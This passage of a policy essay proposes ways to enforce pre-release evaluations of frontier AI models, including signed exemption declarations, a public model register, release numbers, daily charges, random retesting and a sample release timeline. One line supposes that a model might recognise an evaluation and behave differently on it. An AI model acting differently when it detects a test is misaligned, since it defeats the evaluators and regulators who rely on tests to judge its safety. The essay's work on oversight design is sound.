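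California's lawsuit is the most serious challenge to the prediction about fines. A penalty for misleading the public would fit the prediction. If a court instead penalises OpenAI mainly because its test environment was unsafe, that would not strictly contradict the prediction, which concerns poor assessments. But it would show that a state can win a technical argument against a leading AI company.

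The White House study is only a rough guide to how well smaller developers comply. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten signatories. But Apple, one of the richest companies in the world, had the lowest score, so company size can't fully explain the results.

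## Designing AI evaluations that will be carried out

California's SB 53 does not block a model's release until a review is done, and its fines are too small to make a developer postpone a launch. If a legislature went further and required an evaluation of every new or substantially changed frontier model before release, it would still have to decide how anyone would notice a missing evaluation, what would happen next, and who would do the testing.

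### A signature when the law does not apply

A legislature could reduce null compliance by requiring any developer that thinks it is exempt to file a one-page declaration before release, signed by a named executive. The developer would report how much computing power it used, how it measured that amount, and why it considers the model exempt.

The declaration has to cover more models than the evaluation duty does, or a developer could decide privately that it owes neither. If evaluations were due above 10²⁶ operations, declarations could be due above 10²⁵. Suppose a company used 7 × 10²⁵ operations for a model's initial training and 4 × 10²⁵ to refine it. California counts both, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶, but a company that counted only the initial training would think it was exempt from evaluation. If the declaration form asked for both figures, an official could spot the mistake in minutes.

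British military lawyers already keep similar records when they decide that equipment needs no weapons review. The form would add little work for developers, since they already have to estimate how much computing they use to know whether the law applies.

A dishonest company could sign a false declaration, but a prosecutor would find a false number easier to prove than an unrecorded misjudgement. An executive who has to sign will also probably ask an engineer to check. The Massachusetts Legislature's proposed *Amendment #166 to H5562* would make large developers certify each year that they comply with their own safety frameworks. That would help with companies that accept they are covered, but a company that thought it was exempt would not submit a certification.

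### A register that shows what is missing

The regulator could keep a public register with an entry for every covered model. It would open the entry when the developer reported crossing the computing threshold, and record the due date, the evaluator, the version tested and the date the results arrived. If no results came, the entry would stay on the register with blank fields. If 40 evaluations fell due in a year and 34 arrived on time, anyone could calculate from the register that 85% were on time.

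The American trial registry let researchers do this for clinical trials, although they could not count trials that nobody had registered. Officials could reduce that gap for AI by comparing the register with the signed declarations and outside estimates of computing power. They should also keep old versions of each entry, because New York's employers often overwrote their bias audits.

A register of models should cost a modest amount to run. California's Government Operations Agency expected a registry of AI *auditors* to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), which analysed an early draft of that bill. A register of models might have only a few dozen new entries a year, though its staff would have to follow up on missing ones.

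Developers could object that rivals would learn about unreleased models. The regulator could list a model under a code name and withhold the details until release or for six months, whichever is shorter. Without the six-month limit, a company could keep a model's details off the public record by using it only internally.

### Who could hold a model back

A developer can ignore a blank entry on a register, so a legislature might also ban the release of any model that lacks a number from the regulator. The regulator would issue a number for each model that had been evaluated.

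Officials could issue the number after checking only that a qualified evaluator had tested the version about to go on sale. This check resembles a journal editor looking up a trial's registration date, and should take a day or two. Alternatively, officials could read the results and decide whether the model was safe enough, as the FDA does with drugs.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to judge whether AI models are safe. His June essay, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), compares AI models with aeroplanes and argues that officials should block or reverse the release of those that fail high safety standards. A US Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and would impose a duty of care on AI companies, Stan reported.

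Experts don't yet agree on what counts as safe enough, so a check on whether the evaluation is complete could start sooner than a check against a safety standard. A dangerous model would pass if its evaluation was complete, but officials would know about the danger before the release and could use any other powers they had.

Other organisations could ask for the number too. A cloud company could refuse to host a model without one, much as port officials detain a tanker without the right certificate. However, Google and Microsoft both sell cloud computing and develop models, so they would be checking themselves and their competitors. A developer with its own data centres might not need a cloud company.

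Government buyers are more promising. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends making audits a condition of public contracts, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. Suppose the hypothetical developer with $10 billion in annual revenue gets 3% of it from government. If agencies stopped buying from it for 30 days because an evaluation was missing, it would lose about $25 million. Even with a 90% chance of that happening, the expected loss of $22 million would exceed the $19.6 million cost of running a test and delaying the launch by a week. This condition would have little effect on a company that sells almost nothing to governments.

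California has already moved to require AI companies seeking state contracts to address risks such as bias and harmful content, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Adding an evaluation number to the contract paperwork would be a small further step.

Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require the frontier AI companies they buy from to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. An insurer might then demand an evaluation before selling a policy, much as American health insurers generally refuse to pay for unapproved drugs. But if the policy pays at most $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion. Insurers therefore have more reason to prevent common, moderate losses than the catastrophes that frontier AI laws address.

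### The case against gates

A gate delays careful developers as well as careless ones. A 30-day wait would cost the hypothetical developer about $82 million in sales. Customers would lose too, especially if the new model was safer than the one they had to keep using. Evaluators can shorten the wait by testing early versions, but they still have to check the final one.

Bottlenecks could make the delay much longer than the test itself. Suppose ten developers submit 87 models and updates a year, and testing each one takes a team two weeks on average. If submissions arrive at random and some tests take much longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives the following waits.

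| Evaluation teams | Share of time they are busy | Average wait before testing starts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | Keeps growing |
| 4 | 83% | 14 days |
| 5 | 67% | 3 days |
| 6 | 56% | Under 1 day |

Cutting one of the five teams would raise the average wait from three days to two weeks. A government might be tempted to do so because the five teams would be idle a third of the time, but an evaluation office, like a fire station, needs spare capacity to respond quickly.

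Gates also make it more valuable to influence the gatekeeper. AI expertise is scarce, and the same people move between companies, research groups and government. Since working on the Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 by Ziosi and others, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another a California state agency, and an adviser OpenAI. None of this suggests that anyone acted improperly, but an official who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to hold up its product. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors. These would reduce the conflict of interest but make it harder to recruit auditors. Large developers can also afford the staff to deal with a demanding regulator, so a gate may protect them from smaller rivals.

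Requiring an evaluation only before release may also encourage companies to keep their best models for themselves. While waiting for clearance to release a model, the developer can use it to write code and build the next one, with fewer outsiders watching. The law could also require an evaluation before widespread internal use, but a regulator would struggle to enforce that without tips from staff. If developers had to register models during training, officials would at least know the models exist.

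These problems are good reasons to start with a completeness check and a short deadline. A government that gives officials the power to judge safety before it has enough evaluators could face long queues or hasty approvals.

### Charges that start automatically

The FDA has to win a hearing before it can fine a sponsor for missing trial results. AI evaluation rules could instead impose a daily charge as soon as the register shows a release without the required evaluation.

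The daily charge has to exceed what the developer gains by releasing early, which is about $2.7 million a day in the running example. A daily charge of 0.03% of annual revenue would be $3 million for this developer and $150,000 for a company with revenue of $500 million. After eight hours, the developer would owe as much as SB 53's maximum fine.

An automatic charge could punish a company for a clerical error. The regulator could waive the charge if the company finished the evaluation before the release but failed to file it. The company could also appeal and get a refund with interest if it won, but the charge would keep accruing during the appeal. Officials should use the charge only for missing evaluations, because a dispute about a test's quality needs a hearing.

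Some developers would still choose to pay the charge rather than comply. If a model earned far more than expected, paying $3 million a day could be worth it. India's Supreme Court raised the same objection to late environmental clearances.

### No approval after the fact

A developer that released a model without an evaluation should have to withdraw the model, join the queue for testing, and give up the money it made from the model. The register would permanently mark the evaluation as late, even if the model passed.

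Withdrawing a model could disrupt hospitals or businesses that already rely on it. But deploying a model, unlike demolishing a hospital, can usually be reversed within days, because customers can go back to the previous model. The regulator could give essential services a short transition period and bar the developer from taking new customers during it. Waiting too long would make the disruption worse, since more customers would come to depend on the model.

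The law should make an exception for emergencies. A developer that finds a serious security flaw should be able to release a repaired model immediately and have it evaluated within, say, 14 days. The law would have to define emergencies in advance so that companies could not use the exception to excuse an ordinary launch afterward.

Withdrawal does not work for open-weight models, because a developer can't retrieve copies that people have downloaded. Those models have to be evaluated before release.

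### Building a supply of evaluators

Johnson (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, but that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. One pitfall is that a legislature can require more audits than qualified people can do.

California has begun by regulating auditors. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. The agency will consider whether these auditors have enough technical staff and are free of the developer's control. A developer may pay them, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

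AB 1405 requires the state to open a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, unregistered auditors may not sell audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, according to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). That description fits checks of whether a company followed its safety framework better than tests of what its model can do. Anyone will be able to report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which can investigate and remove the auditor from the registry. The final law bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a client during an audit, but it omits an earlier draft's ban on taking one for 12 months afterwards.

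SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an auditor, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls its framework voluntary. The one incentive is that if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can treat an audit that met the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

Starting with the auditors makes some sense. The Assembly committee found that legislators had removed audit requirements from several earlier bills, including SB 53. It thought the main obstacle was the lack of rules about who could do the audits and by what standards. But few people will train as auditors if no one is required to buy audits. Illinois will create some demand when its mandatory audits begin in 2028. New York might have added more, but legislators dropped an audit requirement from the RAISE Act after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according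 to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026).

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both California laws because it feared a separate state system while national and international standards were still developing. SB 813 partly addresses this concern by telling the agency to follow existing standards and accept similar audits where practicable. OpenAI supported both laws and urged Congress to set mandatory national requirements. A draft House bill would do so by requiring large developers to hire a federally licensed auditor twice a year.

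### Evaluations every four months

Massachusetts may go further than California. In July the state Senate approved a provision under which outside evaluators would have to check the most powerful models for catastrophic risks. The provision is part of an economic development bill, and the House version of that bill contains no AI provisions (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Negotiators have been trying to reconcile the two versions since 30 July. If they and both chambers don't agree by 5 January 2027, the bill lapses.

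*Senate No. 3224* (Massachusetts Senate, 2026), an amendment offered the day before the Senate vote, shows how the duty could work. It would require a large developer to publish a risk report at least every 180 days and have an outside evaluator examine its models at least every 120 days. The report would also cover internal models materially more capable than anything the company had released. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, test the company's most capable models and publish any disagreement with the company's conclusions.

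A fixed deadline is easy to enforce because nobody has to decide whether an update counts as a "substantial modification". But a company that updates its model every six weeks could release two or three updates between evaluations. A combined rule would require a test before each new generation of models and use the 120-day deadline to cover smaller updates.

Under the amendment, the state's attorney general would write qualifications for evaluators and look for ways to pool their funding. Until that funding existed, developers could pay evaluators directly. Developers could be required to hire evaluators starting in January 2027, but the attorney general would have a year from the act's effective date to produce this plan. Developers might have to choose evaluators before the state had explained who was qualified.

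Anthropic disagrees with other large technology companies over the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI warned of confusion (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). The amendment closely resembles a framework that Anthropic published in June, including the instruction that evaluators judge whether redactions are appropriate. The resemblance doesn't make the amendment a bad idea, but legislators should ask other experts what Anthropic's version leaves out.

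### Funding evaluators and setting deadlines

An AI law could copy the Gujarat factory experiment by charging developers a levy to pay for evaluations and having the regulator assign evaluators at random. If an evaluation costs $400,000, 87 a year would cost about $35 million. Keeping evaluation teams idle a third of the time to avoid queues would raise that to about $52 million. A levy proportional to revenue would put most of the cost on the largest companies.

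Developers would object that a randomly assigned evaluator might not understand their systems. The regulator could draw only from evaluators with the right expertise and let a developer reject one for a stated conflict of interest.

The evaluator also needs a deadline, for instance 21 days after it gets full access to the model. The countdown should pause if the developer withholds something. If the evaluator is at fault for missing the deadline, the developer could get its fee back and release the model to 1% of its customers while a second evaluator finishes the work within 14 days. Allowing a full release would reward developers for overwhelming an evaluator with documents, and blocking release completely would penalize them for the evaluator's mistake. FDA staff keep to deadlines on drug applications, which suggests that a well-funded reviewer can usually finish on time.

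Evaluators embedded in a company could start even earlier. They would work alongside its engineers and test versions that outsiders never see, much as one British military lawyer follows a missile throughout its development. But a person who works with the same engineers for years may start to see problems the way they do. To stay independent, an embedded evaluator could answer to the regulator and rotate to another company every year or two.

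### Checking a company's own promises

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an outside reviewer assess whether a developer followed its own safety framework, which an evaluation of the model does not show. Such a reviewer could have checked whether OpenAI assigned the risk tiers that it never published.

Homewood and colleagues describe reviews of varying strength. In the most modest, a large accounting firm reads the company's policy documents, and the company announces that a review took place but doesn't have to delay anything until the result. In the most thorough, the firm works with subject experts every year, examines technical systems and interviews staff, and the company postpones certain actions until it complies in key areas. The modest version could easily become paper compliance, since the public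 would not learn what the reviewer had found.

Outside reviewers can discover problems that staff have kept from their managers, although employees may also censor themselves. Reviews also bring security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found third parties caused 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A developer can limit these risks by having reviewers read sensitive documents on its premises and by logging every file they open.

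A company can also pass a compliance review by following a weak framework perfectly. The broader audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would compare its practices with regulations and industry best practice. They describe four levels of assurance. The best current work reaches the first, and auditors can't yet achieve the top two. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. Under their proposal, audit findings would expire when the facts behind them changed, possibly within days of a major update.

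Brundage and colleagues also want a body that oversees the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. Such a body could help prevent a market in cheap, lenient audits like the one in Gujarat.

### Testing some models twice

The regulator could also choose one model in five at random and, without warning the company, have a different team test the version customers use. This would catch both careless evaluations and companies that submit one version and sell another.

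Suppose a fifth of submissions are tested a second time, and the second test has an 80% chance of exposing a false report. Each false report then has a 16% chance of exposure. A developer that releases a model or update every six weeks submits nearly nine reports a year. If all of them were false, the chance of catching at least one would be about 78%. Retesting a fifth of the 87 submissions would cost about $7 million a year.

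Two teams can test the same model honestly and get different results by chance. If a model succeeds at 20% of dangerous tasks and each team tries 100 different ones, their results could differ by ten percentage points. The regulator should investigate only larger gaps, and repeat the test before accusing anyone. The second team should also use different methods, in case the model recognised the first test.

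### One release from start to finish

Suppose the law has all these features, there are five evaluation teams, and the developer with $10 billion in revenue plans to release a new model on 1 September.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Training passes 10²⁶ operations. The developer notifies the regulator, which opens a register entry under a code name and assigns an evaluator at random. |
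| 24 June | The evaluator spends a week testing an early version before the developer lets all its engineers use it. |
| 3 August | The developer submits a nearly final version and gives the evaluator full access. |
| 6 August | Testing begins after a three-day wait. |
| 20 August | The evaluator reports that safeguards against help with biological weapons failed in 12 of 200 attempts. |
| 26 August | The developer has strengthened the safeguards. The evaluator tries another 200 times and gets through once. |
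| 28 August | The evaluator files its report. The regulator confirms that it covers the version about to go on sale, and issues a number. |
| 1 September | The developer releases the model and publishes a summary of the report. Cloud companies and government buyers check the number. |
| 17 September | The regulator picks the model for a random second test. |
| 13 October | The developer releases an update. An executive signs a declaration that it is too minor to need a new evaluation, and attaches test scores to support this. |

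If the evaluator had missed its 24 August deadline, the developer could still have released the model to 1% of its customers on 1 September while a second team finished the tests.

If the August tests had instead revealed a problem that took an extra two weeks to fix, waiting would have cost the developer about $38 million in sales. If it had launched on 1 September anyway, it would have owed $42 million in charges by the middle of the month. Government agencies would also have stopped buying from it, and it would have had to withdraw the model and hand over what it had earned.
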